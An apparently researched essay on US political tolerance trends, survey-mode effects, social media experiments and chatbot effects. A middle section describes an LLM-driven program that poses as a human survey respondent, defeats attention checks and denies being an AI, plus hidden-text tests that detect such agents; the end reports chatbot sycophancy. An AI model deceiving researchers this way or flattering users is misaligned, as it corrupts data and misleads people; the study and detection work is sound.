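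People with more like-minded discussion partners were less tolerant, while the number of opposing partners mattered much less. Mutz notes that intolerant people may seek out those who agree with them, so the influence could run either way. People with more like-minded networks also knew fewer good reasons for the other side's positions, relative to the reasons they could give for their own. The gap between reasons for their own side and reasons for the other side more than doubled from 1996 to 2020.

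If like-minded company reduces tolerance, a chatbot that agrees with its user might do the same, even if the user talks to opponents as much as before. Mutz's data can't be used to test this, because the last interviews took place two years before ChatGPT's release. The data also give reason to be cautious about assuming that online conversation works like talk between friends, since only 2% of the discussion partners people named in 2020 came from social media or elsewhere online, although the survey repeatedly reminded them to include such people.

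### Trusting people who are different

The most widely reported recent figure comes from Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026), which found that 70% of respondents were hesitant or unwilling to trust someone different from themselves. The online survey covered 33,938 people in 28 countries in October and November 2025. The share was 90% in Japan, 81% in Germany, 76% in Britain and 70% in the United States.

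The question covered four kinds of difference: core values, the facts and sources a person relies on, their approach to solving society's problems, and their culture or background. For each kind, respondents chose one of five answers, scored from 1 to 5:

- 1: definitely could not trust such a person
- 2: probably not
- 3: probably yes
- 4: definitely yes
- 5: already trust someone like this

Edelman averaged the four scores, leaving out "don't know" answers. It classed an average of 2.5 or below as "unwilling", 2.51 to 3.49 as "hesitant", and 3.5 or above as "open".

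Someone who answered "probably yes" to all four therefore averages 3.0, and Edelman counts them as hesitant, which puts them in the 70%. Someone who would probably trust people who differ in two of the ways, but probably not people who differ in the other two, averages 2.5 and counts as "unwilling". Of the 70%, 40 points are hesitant and 30 are unwilling. The figure would be much smaller if it included only people who lean towards distrust.

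Press coverage made the result sound even stronger. Fortune (2026) wrote that people with an "insular" mindset don't want to talk to, work for or share a space with anyone with a different world view. The question was only about trust, and a person can distrust someone who believes different facts and still work with them.

Some of Edelman's other questions come closer to measuring everyday intolerance. Among employees, 42% said they would rather change departments than report to a manager with very different values, and 34% said they would put less effort into helping a project leader with vastly different political or social beliefs. Both figures include people who agreed only mildly.

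The 70% has no trend. Edelman prints the change since the previous year for many of its measures but gives no earlier figure for this one, so it can't show that trust in people who are different has fallen, before or after ChatGPT's release. The age pattern doesn't suggest that chatbots are responsible either. The share was 63% among people aged 18 to 34, who in the United States use chatbots the most, and 80% among those aged 55 and over. (Older people may always have been more wary, so this is weak evidence.)

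Edelman does have a trend for one related measure, the share of people who get news at least weekly from sources with a different political leaning. It fell by 6 points in a year, to 39%, with significant falls in 20 of the 28 countries. This happened while chatbots were spreading, but the question is about news habits, not tolerance. The figure would also fall if people followed less news of any kind.

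Edelman also asked which recent event had most affected people's trust in others or in institutions. Inflation and misinformation each got 20%, the pandemic 17%, and the growing use of AI platforms such as ChatGPT 10%. People may have misjudged what affected their trust, and some may have gained trust rather than lost it.

Edelman, a public relations firm, has a commercial interest in the subject. It concludes in its report that employers are best placed to bring distrustful groups together, and it offers businesses a "playbook" for doing so. This is a reason to look closely at how the firm chose its categories and headlines, but not to doubt the answers themselves. In countries where few people are online, such as Kenya and Nigeria, the samples also tend to be younger, richer and more urban than the population.

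### Believing that others have become intolerant

For more than a decade, Rasmussen Reports has asked Americans whether people are more or less tolerant of each other's political opinions than in the past. Their answers depend on how they see the rest of the country, which they know mostly from the news.

Long before chatbots, many Americans believed that people were becoming less tolerant of others' political views. In October 2013, 56% of adults thought so, down from 71% a year earlier, according to Rasmussen Reports' *56% Feel Americans Less Tolerant of Others' Political Views* (2013). Among likely voters, Rasmussen Reports' *Voters See Growing Intolerance for Political Opinions* puts the share at 70% just before the 2016 election, 77% in February 2017 and 82% in July 2018. It was back at 77% by January 2021 and had fallen to 71% in 2026.

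The highest of these figures came more than four years before ChatGPT's release, and the 2026 figure equals the one from October 2012. If the majority had been right every time, tolerance would have been falling almost continuously since at least 2012. But the share giving this answer can fall by 15 points in a year, which is hard to explain if people are tracking a steady decline, so the answers seem to follow the political mood.

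In Pew Research Center's *Americans' feelings about politics, polarization and the tone of political discourse* (2023), large majorities similarly said that political debate had become less respectful and less based on facts in the past few years. Pew published the report in September 2023, so most of the period people were judging came before ChatGPT.

People know more about their own relationships than about the whole country, so their answers about those relationships are better evidence. In the July 2026 Rasmussen Reports poll, 46% of voters said political disagreement had affected their relationships with friends and family. In 2018, a third said the 2016 election had done lasting damage to theirs. The 2018 question asked about a narrower cause, one election rather than political disagreement in general, and that alone could account for the gap.

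## How changes in survey method can look like changes in opinion

The biggest fall in Americans' tolerance of a racist speaker appeared in the 2021 General Social Survey, when the pandemic led NORC to stop visiting people at home. Through 2018, interviewers had asked nearly all the questions face to face. In 2021, NORC mailed households invitations to fill in the survey online; 88.3% of respondents did so, and the rest answered by telephone (Sparkman, Wells and colleagues, 2024, *The Effect of Question Presentation in Web-based Surveys*). Interviewers resumed home visits in 2022, when 46% of respondents answered online, 44% face to face, and the others by telephone or in a mixture of ways (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs*).

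As with the feeling thermometer, people may answer differently online than they would to an interviewer (a mode effect), so part of the fall could come from the new method rather than a change in opinion. Pew Research Center (2025) gives the same warning about its large survey of American religion, which used new methods in 2023–24.

### Three ways the switch could move answers

People may answer the racist-speaker question differently when speaking to an interviewer than when filling in a web form. Some might tell an interviewer "not allowed" so as not to seem sympathetic to racists, while others might say "allowed" so as not to seem like censors. Tolerance fell when the survey went online, so the change in method can explain the fall only if the second kind of pressure was stronger, or if people answer more harshly when they read the question than when they hear it.

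Moving a survey online also changes who takes part. Only 17% of the people NORC approached in 2021 responded, compared with about 50% in 2022, according to Religion Watch's *Current Research*. *Switch to Web-Based Surveys During COVID-19 Pandemic Left Out the Most Religious* (Schnabel, Bock and Hout, 2024) argues that the absence of very religious people made religion seem to decline much faster than it did. The share of respondents who would let an opponent of churches teach in a college rose by 2.7 points in 2021 and was back at its 2018 level in 2022. A less religious sample could explain this small rise, since it should be more willing to allow such a teacher.

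The fall in tolerance for the racist is harder to explain this way. In 2022, NORC offered some people the web first and others a face-to-face interview first. Those in the first group who answered online were more often white, married and college-educated than those in the second who answered face to face. College graduates were still somewhat more tolerant of racists than other people in 2018, so a sample with too many of them should have raised the figure.

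An interviewer can record "don't know" when someone volunteers it, but a web form must either display that option or leave it out. Displaying such an option makes a large difference to the results. When Sparkman and colleagues asked web respondents whether older people should live with their grown children and displayed "it depends" as an answer, more than 60% chose it.

The tolerance questions did not display "don't know" in 2021, and almost nobody gave that answer. This can explain very little of the change. In the 2018 General Social Survey, only 23 of 1,574 people answered "don't know" about the racist speaker. If all 23 had chosen "not allowed", tolerance that year would have been 57.0% rather than 57.9%. "Don't knows" about the communist speaker fell from 61 in 2018 to 3 in 2021, but even if all 61 had chosen "allowed", the 2018 figure would have risen by only about one point.

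### How much of the 2021 fall could be mode

Tolerance of the communist speaker rose by 3.4 points in 2021 while tolerance of the racist fell by 9.1. If answering online made people less tolerant in general, both figures should have fallen. An earlier comparison also gives no sign of a general effect. In early 2019, Morgan asked members of NORC's online panel about the Muslim clergyman, and 48.3% would have let him speak, the same share as in the mostly face-to-face survey of 2018. (Newer weights put the 2018 figure at 46.3%, which is still well within sampling error.)

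But there is evidence that the mode effect is specific to the question about the racist speaker. NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* compared answers given online with answers given to interviewers on 163 questions, holding constant age, education, race and other characteristics. It classed 23 questions as likely to be sensitive to mode, including the one about letting a racist speak, where it noted a large difference. It did not flag the questions about letting a racist teach, letting an atheist speak or teach, or keeping an atheist's or a communist's book. The question about the communist speaker was not among the 163.

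NORC did not publish the size or direction of the difference for the racist speaker, and it cautions that differences between online and interview answers don't come from the survey method alone. People who answer online may differ from those who see an interviewer in ways that age and education don't capture. On attitudes in general, *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* found that for 70% of 143 questions, interview answers in 2022 and 2024 were closer than online answers to the 2016–2018 results. This suggests that part of the apparent change since 2018 on many subjects comes from people answering online. But the same pattern would appear if opinion had really moved and people were franker online.

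The return of interviewers in 2022 allows a rough estimate. Suppose that opinion about the racist speaker did not change at all after 2018 and that online answers are $d$ points less tolerant than answers to an interviewer. To produce the 2021 figure, with 88.3% of people online, $d$ would have to satisfy

$$57.9 - 0.883\,d = 48.8, \qquad \text{so } d \approx 10.3.$$

If survey mode alone explained the fall, the figure should have recovered to $57.9 - 0.46 \times 10.3 \approx 53.2\%$ in 2022, when 46% of respondents answered online. It was 51.2% that year and 49.1% in 2024, when NORC used the same design. The 2-point gap in 2022 could be chance, but the 4-point gap in 2024 is about two standard errors, so mode probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

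If there was also a real fall by 2021 that then lasted, the 2021 and 2022 figures together imply that mode accounts for about 5 of the 9 points and real change for about 4. Using the average of 2022 and 2024 instead gives about 3 points for mode and 6 for real change. My best estimate is somewhere in that range, but the standard error of the mode share is about 4 points, so the data are compatible with almost no mode effect and with one that explains nearly all of the 9 points.

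Levine found that the fall came entirely from people on the left. This is some evidence for a real change in opinion, because it isn't obvious why reading a question on a screen would affect only them. However, NORC also found that people answering online were more likely to be classed as independents who lean towards neither party, so survey mode may affect how people describe their politics too.

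### New wording, new weights and missing questions

NORC also changed the questions. Three of the six unpopular people the survey asks about were explicitly men, such as "a man who admits he is a Communist", and NORC wanted wording that didn't specify gender. *An Experiment on Gender-Neutral Wording Changes for the Free Expression Items* (Morgan 2024) reports the results when NORC randomly gave half the sample the old wording and half the new. The new version changes the description of the communist and replaces the homosexual with "a gay person", the clergyman with "an Islamic religious leader" and "he" with "this person".

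The table shows, in percentage points, how much more tolerant people were under the new wording when asked about a speech. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Speaker | 2021 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atheist | −0.8 (2.0) | less than 0.1 (2.8) |
| Racist | −3.1 (2.4) | −4.6 (3.9) |
| Communist | −3.7 (2.3) | +0.4 (3.8) |
| Militarist | −0.8 (2.4) | not asked |
| Gay person | +3.4 (1.4) | not asked |
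| Islamic religious leader | −0.6 (2.4) | −6.3 (3.9) |

Morgan found no consistent pattern. The difference for the communist disappeared in the second round, and a difference for the religious leader appeared. Only the difference for the gay speaker was larger than chance would usually produce, and NORC didn't repeat that question.

The question about a racist speaker may need some caution, since the new wording gave a lower figure both times. Combining the two rounds gives a difference of about −3.5 points with a standard error of 2.0, which could still be chance, especially as it is one of several comparisons. Morgan recommended making the new wording standard from 2026 unless the 2024 results were surprising. If the difference is real, joining the new series to the old one will show a drop of three or four points that comes only from the wording.

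Changing the survey weights can also affect how certain a trend looks. The small declines before the pandemic in tolerance of the racist's teaching and his book were statistically significant in Morgan's earlier report. With newer weights and more respondents, the declines are almost the same size but less certain, because the chance of seeing changes this large without a real trend has risen from about 2% to 8 or 9%.

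NORC dropped the questions about the militarist and the gay person after 2021 to make time for other questions. Average tolerance can therefore appear to fall even if opinions haven't changed. In 2018, the average share who would allow a speech was 69.2% across all six targets. Without the militarist (71.5%) and the gay person (89.5%), the same answers average 63.6%. An average that runs past 2021 has to use only the four remaining targets in every year.

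The fall in tolerance of the militarist, which Levine links to the attack on the Capitol, rests on a single survey round that people took almost entirely online. NORC can't check the fall against later rounds, which mixed survey methods.

### Answers that no person gave

Large language models could also distort surveys by filling them in. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes online surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini model. It answers as a person with an invented age, income, education and state, and remembers its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent. It moves the mouse, pauses as if reading, and makes typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions survey firms use to catch careless people and simple bots. When asked to type 17 if human and the first digits of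 pi if an AI, it always typed 17.

This shows that a program can complete a survey undetected, but not that many do. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that a program that can fill in a survey from a link would still have to join a panel, build a credible history and avoid the firm's checks on devices and accounts. They also distinguish such programs from people who use a chatbot to help write their answers. One co-author works for the survey firm Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the matter.

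In a 2026 study funded by Prolific, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably didn't write, but about 16% of the 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk did, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The suspicious responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which fits scripted bots better than chatbots. Westwood objected that Prolific hasn't let outsiders test its detection tool.

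Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published their methods in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* and first tried their tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept five tests that people rarely failed and AI programs often did, such as instructions in transparent text that only a program would read.

| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
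| --- | --- |
| People taking the survey in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Some of these failures are probably people who pasted in text, so the figures don't measure the share of respondents that were AI programs. But one program, whose designer knew the tests in advance, was never caught, though it cost $6.23 per survey to run, more than the $1 the survey paid. Most samples had only 100 or 200 people.

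If a share $c$ of a survey's answers are automated, a fraction $a$ of those are tolerant, and a fraction $h$ of real people's answers are tolerant, its estimate of tolerance will be off by $c(a-h)$. In surveys, the share of young Americans willing to allow insults to the flag fell from 71% to 43%. Even if every automated answer were intolerant, about 39% of the 2024 answers would have to be automated to produce this fall without any change in real people's answers. That much automation seems very unlikely outside Mechanical Turk.

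FIRE's student surveys allow a better check on random clicking. The question about violence has four answers, so a bot choosing at random would pick "always acceptable" a quarter of the time. Only 2% of students chose it in 2025, so at most about 8% of the answers could have been random. Those random answers would have raised the share accepting violence by less than 4 points, but the share has risen 14 points since 2022.

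Answers from a language model could push the figure the other way. Westwood's program refused to endorse two statements on a scale that measures a wish for chaos, probably because of its safety training. A program like this would presumably say that violence is never acceptable. If so, and if only about one answer in eleven came from such programs, a steady 34% would look like a fall to the 31% that FIRE reported in 2026, even though people's opinions had not changed.

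The surveys most at risk rely on people who sign up to answer questions online, usually for a reward. These include the Future of Free Speech surveys and the Polarization Research Lab's weekly tracking, which both use YouGov, and FIRE's student polls, which use College Pulse. Zhang and colleagues tested neither company, so it is unknown how exposed these surveys are. The Polarization Research Lab dropped people who failed an attention check from its analysis of 2022 and 2023, but this would not stop a program like Westwood's.

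Fake respondents are less of a risk when the survey organisation draws addresses at random and invites the people who live there, because nobody can enrol large numbers of invented people in such a sample. NORC does this for the General Social Survey, and Mutz's panel also recruited by address. An invited person could still use a chatbot to answer, but has little reason to when a question takes one click. The General Social Survey also still interviews many people face to face, so each round includes answers that no program could have given.

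## Causes proposed for the changes before 2022

Changes in survey method explain only part of how tolerance changed before ChatGPT. The norm against demeaning speech is one possible cause of the fall in tolerance of racists. Most of the other proposed causes are meant to explain political division or hostility between parties, and researchers have rarely tested whether they affect tolerance.

### Party sorting and cues from leaders

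Sorting is the process by which people's party, ideological label and views on separate issues come to line up. Politicians signal which views belong together, and their supporters adopt all of them or change parties. Once most people have sorted, a Democrat and a Republican who meet are likely to disagree about almost everything, which could make it easier for them to dislike each other.

Sorting is hard to tell apart from a real change in views. If a left-wing Republican starts calling herself a Democrat, the average Republican moves to the right and the average Democrat may move to the left, though nobody has changed their mind. *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by ignoring party labels. It used 14 questions on social issues, the economy and racial inequality that ANES asked between 1988 and 2024. For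 each year, an algorithm split the respondents into two groups so that answers within each group were as similar as possible. The researchers then calculated the distance between the groups' average answers to each question, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the 14 distances.

This distance grew from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024, which is equivalent to going from 1.3 to 2.2 steps apart on a seven-point question. Nearly all of the increase came between 2008 and 2020, and the distance then fell slightly by 2024. The spread of views inside each group and the relative size of the groups hardly changed.

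People also increasingly identified with the party or ideology that matched their views. By 2024, 30% more people in the right-wing group called themselves Republicans than in 1988, and 51% more people in the left-wing group called themselves liberals, according to the University of Cambridge's *Political division in the US surged from 2008 onwards*. People on the right are now reliably more restrictive about abortion than people on the left, which was not the case in 1988.

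Young thinks people pick up cues from political elites about which views go together, but this doesn't easily explain why the two sides moved so unequally. The left-wing group was 31.5% more socially liberal in 2024 than in 1988, while the right-wing group was only 2.8% more conservative. If voters simply followed their leaders, the right-wing group should have moved further, because Republican leaders had moved to the right. Cues may still affect which views people combine and which label they choose, without pulling them all the way to their leaders' positions.

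The dates are also a problem, because Americans' ratings of the other party were already falling in the 1980s and 1990s, when the distance between the two groups on issues was steady. ANES moved partly online while that distance was growing. If online respondents give more divided answers on issues, as they do on warmth, some of the increase could come from the change in method.

Sorting is also a poor general explanation for intolerance. In the General Social Survey, tolerance of communists, atheists, militarists and homosexuals kept rising between 2008 and 2018, when the two groups were moving apart fastest. The left's movement fits Levine's finding that the fall in tolerance of racist speakers came from people on the left, but a change in beliefs about race would explain that fall without sorting.

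### Perceived threat

People may tolerate a speaker they dislike until the speaker starts to look dangerous. Ohler (2025), in *From Online Feeds to Hostile Beliefs*, a thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, reviews earlier research on intolerance, including work by Gibson and Duch and by Marcus and colleagues, who found that people are less willing to tolerate a group when they feel threatened by it.

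The American record broadly fits this. Between 1954, at the height of the Red Scare, and 1974, the share of people who would let a communist speak rose by 32 points. But the share who would let an atheist speak rose by 25 points, and few people can have feared atheists as much as they feared Soviet agents. If the 25-point rise measures the effect of everything except the fading Red Scare, such as longer schooling, then less fear of communists explains only about 7 of the 32 points. That estimate is probably too low, since many Americans in the 1950s associated atheism with communism.

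The attack on the Capitol in January 2021 is the most recent case from before ChatGPT. Tolerance of advocates of military rule fell about equally on the left and the right, as we would expect if both sides had seen a new danger. Because the attack came partway through NORC's interviews, comparing answers from before and after it would test the threat explanation fairly directly. If that explanation is right, tolerance should also recover once the danger seems to have passed, but NORC has not asked the question since.

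Tolerance for the racist speaker had not recovered by 2024. Fear could explain this only if the fear lasted for years and mostly affected the left.

The main objection to the threat explanation is that hatred may come before fear. Someone who hates a group will readily believe that it is dangerous, so fear and intolerance can be correlated even if fear does not cause intolerance. Ohler cites research by Gibson and Gouws and by Halperin and colleagues that puts group identity and hatred ahead of threat as sources of intolerance. Telling the two explanations apart requires an experiment that changes only how dangerous a group seems.

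### Partisan television and the internet

Political division in the United States grew fastest among the people who used the internet least, according to *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017). This is evidence against the proposal that the internet divides people by letting them choose news that suits them and avoid everyone who disagrees. The paper combines nine measures from ANES, including warmth towards the two parties and voting for the same party in presidential and House elections, into one index. Between 1996 and 2012, the index rose by 0.18 for all adults, 0.38 for people aged 75 and over, and 0.05 for people under 40. In 2012, fewer than 20% of the older group used social media, compared with 80% of the younger one.

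The study left out people who took the 2012 survey online, so the move to online interviews can't explain its result. The result also held when the researchers added the 2016 election. Brown University's *Web use does not account for the rapid growth in political polarization* (2017) reports that, in the published version, the gap in warmth between the parties grew three times as fast among people aged 65 and over as among those aged 18 to 39.

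This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the internet explanation, but it has two weaknesses. The group aged 75 and over had different members in 2012 than in 1996, so some of the rise could come from one generation replacing another. The internet could also affect people who never use it. For example, young activists who become angrier online might push their party to choose a harsher candidate, whom older people then see on television. Boxell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue, in a brief for the Cato Institute, that such spillovers would have to be quite large relative to the direct effect for the internet to be the main cause.

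Partisan television fits the age pattern better, because older Americans watch the most television. Fox News and MSNBC both started in 1996, the first year of the comparison. A channel that takes one side could make its viewers colder towards the other side by showing mostly that side's worst behaviour. In one experiment, researchers paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month, and the viewers came to trust Fox News less. But trust in a channel is different from warmth towards a party. The age pattern is also weak evidence, because older people differ from younger ones in many other ways. Hostility was already rising before either channel existed, so partisan television could at most have sped it up.

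### Experiments on Facebook and X

On social media, unlike the rest of the internet, friends and algorithms choose much of what a person sees. Algorithms that favour whatever gets a reaction could fill a feed with agreeable or enraging posts. Researchers can test this proposed cause by experiment, unlike most of the others, by changing people's feeds or paying them to leave the platform.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) ran the largest deactivation trial, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They recruited people who used either platform for more than 15 minutes a day. They paid $150 to a random 27% of them to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and $25 to the rest to stay off for one week. Afterwards they measured hostility by asking how favourably people viewed each party's supporters and candidates, and how smart they thought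 the people in each party were.

Leaving Facebook lowered hostility by 0.031 standard deviations and leaving Instagram lowered it by 0.030. Neither effect was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. They cite an estimate that hostility between parties has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so the Facebook effect, if real, would undo about a year and a half of the trend. People who left Facebook spent about a quarter of the time this freed on Instagram, other social media and news apps, so the trial compares Facebook with whatever replaced it.

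In a smaller trial that Allcott and Gentzkow had run before the 2018 midterms, leaving Facebook for a month reduced division over political issues by 0.10 standard deviations. The effect on hostility was 0.06 standard deviations and not significant. Gentzkow suggests in SIEPR's *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge* that people hear so much about politics during a presidential campaign that Facebook adds little. This is plausible, but the trials also asked about different issues. A French trial, reported in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, found effects close to zero on hostility between parties and between ideological camps.

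Other experiments left people on the platform and changed what they saw. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third during the 2020 campaign showed users less uncivil language and more content from the other side, but did not measurably change their hostility. Replacing the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarization either. Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in these 2020 studies. Under the terms of the deactivation trial, the academics controlled the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

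In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted users' opinions in a conservative direction on matters such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. It did not change which party they identified with or how they felt about the other party.

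Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not reverse the shift. People had started following conservative activists while the algorithm was on, and they kept seeing those accounts after it was off. This may help explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiments, which switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years, found so little.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found a clearer effect by targeting hostile posts. They built a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds on X as they loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence, and the extension acted on posts with at least four. In one experiment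 it moved these posts far down the feed, and in a separate one it inserted extra ones. After a week, people who saw fewer of them rated supporters of the other party 2.1 points warmer on a feeling thermometer than a control group did, and people who saw more rated them 2.5 points colder.

Each result is only about two standard errors from zero, but the two experiments used different people and the effects were in opposite directions, as the explanation predicts. The difference between them is about three standard errors, which is fairly convincing. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect to roughly three years of change in national feeling. People took the survey the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show how long the effect lasted. By then, the extra anger and sadness they had reported while scrolling no longer showed up.

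| Experiment | People | What changed | Effect on party hostility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook, 2018 | 2,897 | A month off the platform | 0.06 SD lower, not significant |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | Six weeks off, compared with one | 0.03 SD lower, not significant |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | Six weeks off, compared with one | 0.03 SD lower, not significant |
| Facebook, 2020 | 23,377 | A third less like-minded content | None measurable |
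| X, 2023 | About 5,000 | Algorithm on or off for seven weeks | None |
| X, 2024 | 727 | Hostile posts pushed down for a week | 2.1 points warmer |
| X, 2024 | 529 | Hostile posts added for a week | 2.5 points colder |

(SD stands for standard deviation. If the gap in warmth between the parties has a standard deviation of about 30 points, 0.03 SD is about one point.)

These experiments mainly measured feelings and opinions, so they don't show whether social media makes people less willing to let opponents speak. In a survey of 120 students, Ohler found no correlation between how much political content they saw on social media and how intolerant they were. But in a sample that small, a correlation must reach about 0.18 to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a modest one.

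Haidt and Lukianoff have proposed a less direct route, in which social media damaged young people's mental health and universities responded by restricting speech that might harm them. Ohler cites Kaufmann's finding that mental health doesn't significantly predict intolerance of other viewpoints. That counts against the idea that distress makes students intolerant, but it doesn't test whether universities restricted speech in response to that distress.

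### Circles of close friends

Thurner, Hofer and Korbel (2025), in *Why more social interactions lead to more polarization in societies*, argue that polarization jumped because people came to have more close friends. They combined 30 surveys of more than 57,000 people in Europe and the United States, and estimate that the average number of close friends rose from 2.2 in 2000 to 4.1 in 2024. They date the sharp increase to around 2008, when smartphones and social media were spreading. To measure polarization, they used Pew surveys, in which the share of Americans with consistently liberal views rose from 14% in 1999 to 31% in 2017, and the share with consistently conservative views from 6% to 16%.

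Their computer model connects the two trends. Each simulated person has a set of yes-or-no opinions and a fixed number of contacts, who are friends if they mostly agree and enemies if they mostly disagree. The program flips one opinion of a randomly chosen person, who usually keeps the new opinion only if it brings them closer to their friends or further from their enemies. With few contacts, the population settles into many small clusters with different mixtures of views. Above a critical number of contacts, the clusters suddenly merge into two hostile camps, much as water freezes at a certain temperature. Petrova (2026) explains in *A computational model explains the sudden rise in societal division* that the change is also hard to undo, because the number of contacts would have to fall far below the critical point before the camps broke up.

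Thurner concludes in the Complexity Science Hub's *Researchers find possible cause for increasing polarization* (2025) that someone with only two friends has to tolerate their views to keep them, while someone with five can drop one and still have four. This is a reasonable guess about friendship, but the researchers didn't measure it, and ending a friendship is not the same as wanting to silence someone.

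The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people have more close friends. In *More social interactions, more polarization?* (2026), a letter to the journal that published the research, Völker, Corten and Mollenhorst object that the evidence does not support this increase. Górski, Vaccario and colleagues (2026), in *More connections, higher polarization*, agree that the increase is uncertain and point out that other researchers have long discussed a "friendship recession". An earlier survey finding was also disputed. Between 1985 and 2004, the General Social Survey recorded a fall in the number of people Americans confide in, with nearly three times as many people isolated. Fischer thought the change implausibly large because most other signs of social life had barely changed. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears replied in *Models and Marginals* that any plausible analysis showed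 a clear decline. Since experts disagree about whether close circles shrank before 2004, the claim that they nearly doubled afterwards needs very good evidence.

Mutz's matched surveys partly test the model by Thurner and colleagues. Between 1996 and 2020, nearly all the growth in political discussion partners came from like-minded people, as the model would suggest. But respondents could name only three people, so the surveys would miss growth beyond that.

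Other results fit the model less well. Young and colleagues found that American opinion divided steadily over twelve years, which looks more like gradual change than a sudden jump between 2008 and 2010. In the model, people within each group end up with almost identical opinions, but the study found as much disagreement inside each group in 2024 as in 1988.

The number of close friends at which a society splits is also uncertain. Petrova reports that the simulated society split at about five close contacts, or at four and a half if it included a few people with fixed extreme opinions, while the researchers put the real threshold between three and four. The survey average of 4.1 is above the researchers' estimate but below the threshold in the simulation.

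More connections could still divide people in a different way. A separate model, *Polarisation in increasingly connected societies* (2025), also produces more polarization in denser networks, but makes no quantitative predictions. Górski and colleagues think the growth in connections has been in weak ties, such as acquaintances and online contacts. Their evidence comes from friendships and dislikes among Spanish school pupils. Where weak ties were more common, relationships depended more on who had higher status, and networks with more of these status-based relationships contained more mutual hostility. It is unknown whether the same holds for a country of 260 million adults.

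### What experiments lasting weeks can't measure

The experiments on Facebook and X compare people who live in the same society, so they miss anything that social media does to everyone at once. Suppose that a person's hostility is

$$y_i = a\,u_i + b\,\bar{u},$$

where $u_i$ is 1 if the person uses a platform and 0 if not, and $\bar{u}$ is the share of the whole population that uses it. The number $a$ is the direct effect on a user. The number $b$ covers effects on users and non-users alike, for example because newspapers copy what spreads online or politicians insult each other to get attention there. An experiment that takes some users off the platform compares $a + b\bar{u}$ with $b\bar{u}$, and the difference is just $a$. The effect of the platform on the whole country is $(a+b)\bar{u}$, and $b$ could be anything. Allcott and colleagues give this as one of the main limits of their trial.

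The other difficulty is that the 2020 trial doesn't show whether Facebook's effect accumulates over years. The trial compared groups whose time off Facebook differed by about five weeks, and estimated an effect of 0.031 standard deviations. The effect clearly hasn't accumulated in full, because ten years would then have added about 3.2 standard deviations, some fifteen times the average growth in hostility over a decade. If only a tenth of each five-week effect lasted, ten years would add about 0.3, which is still more than the average decade's growth. If none of it lasted, Facebook would have no cumulative effect. The trial is compatible with either, and with a true effect of zero.

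Studies that compare whole places over longer periods come closer to answering the national question. Lelkes and colleagues, cited by Boxell and colleagues, compared states whose laws made it easier or harder to build broadband networks, and concluded that the new media made existing political tensions worse. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* reports that causal studies in established democracies mostly found that internet and social media use increased polarization. These studies assume that places with faster networks would otherwise have changed in the same way as the others, which no one can fully check. These studies and the trials that found almost no effect could both be right, because a platform can have little effect on the average user in a month and a larger one on a country's politics over ten years.

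## What chatbots do to the views of people who use them

The effects of chatbots are easier to test than most of the causes proposed for the earlier changes, because researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots. Chatbots could harden people's views by agreeing with them, much as Mutz found less tolerance among people with more like-minded friends. They could also moderate views, because they tend to give mainstream answers and can argue patiently with anyone. Experiments support both possibilities, depending largely on how the researchers told the chatbot to behave.

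### Why chatbots agree with their users

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and the company adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If the raters like being agreed with, the model learns to agree. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), chatbots are overly agreeable partly because of this training. A chatbot will probably give an encouraging answer to someone who asks whether films are getting longer, and also to someone who asks whether they are getting shorter.

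People seem to prefer agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people read or receive replies that approved or disapproved of their conduct. People rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for advice.

This preference may have a limit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared a chatbot about as sycophantic as the average commercial one with a version told to be more sycophantic. Users found that version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models and found no sign that sycophancy was increasing over time.

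### Quarrels and the certainty of being right

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models from 2024 and 2025 with people, and found that the models endorsed what a user had done 49% more often. The models also sided with the writer on 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

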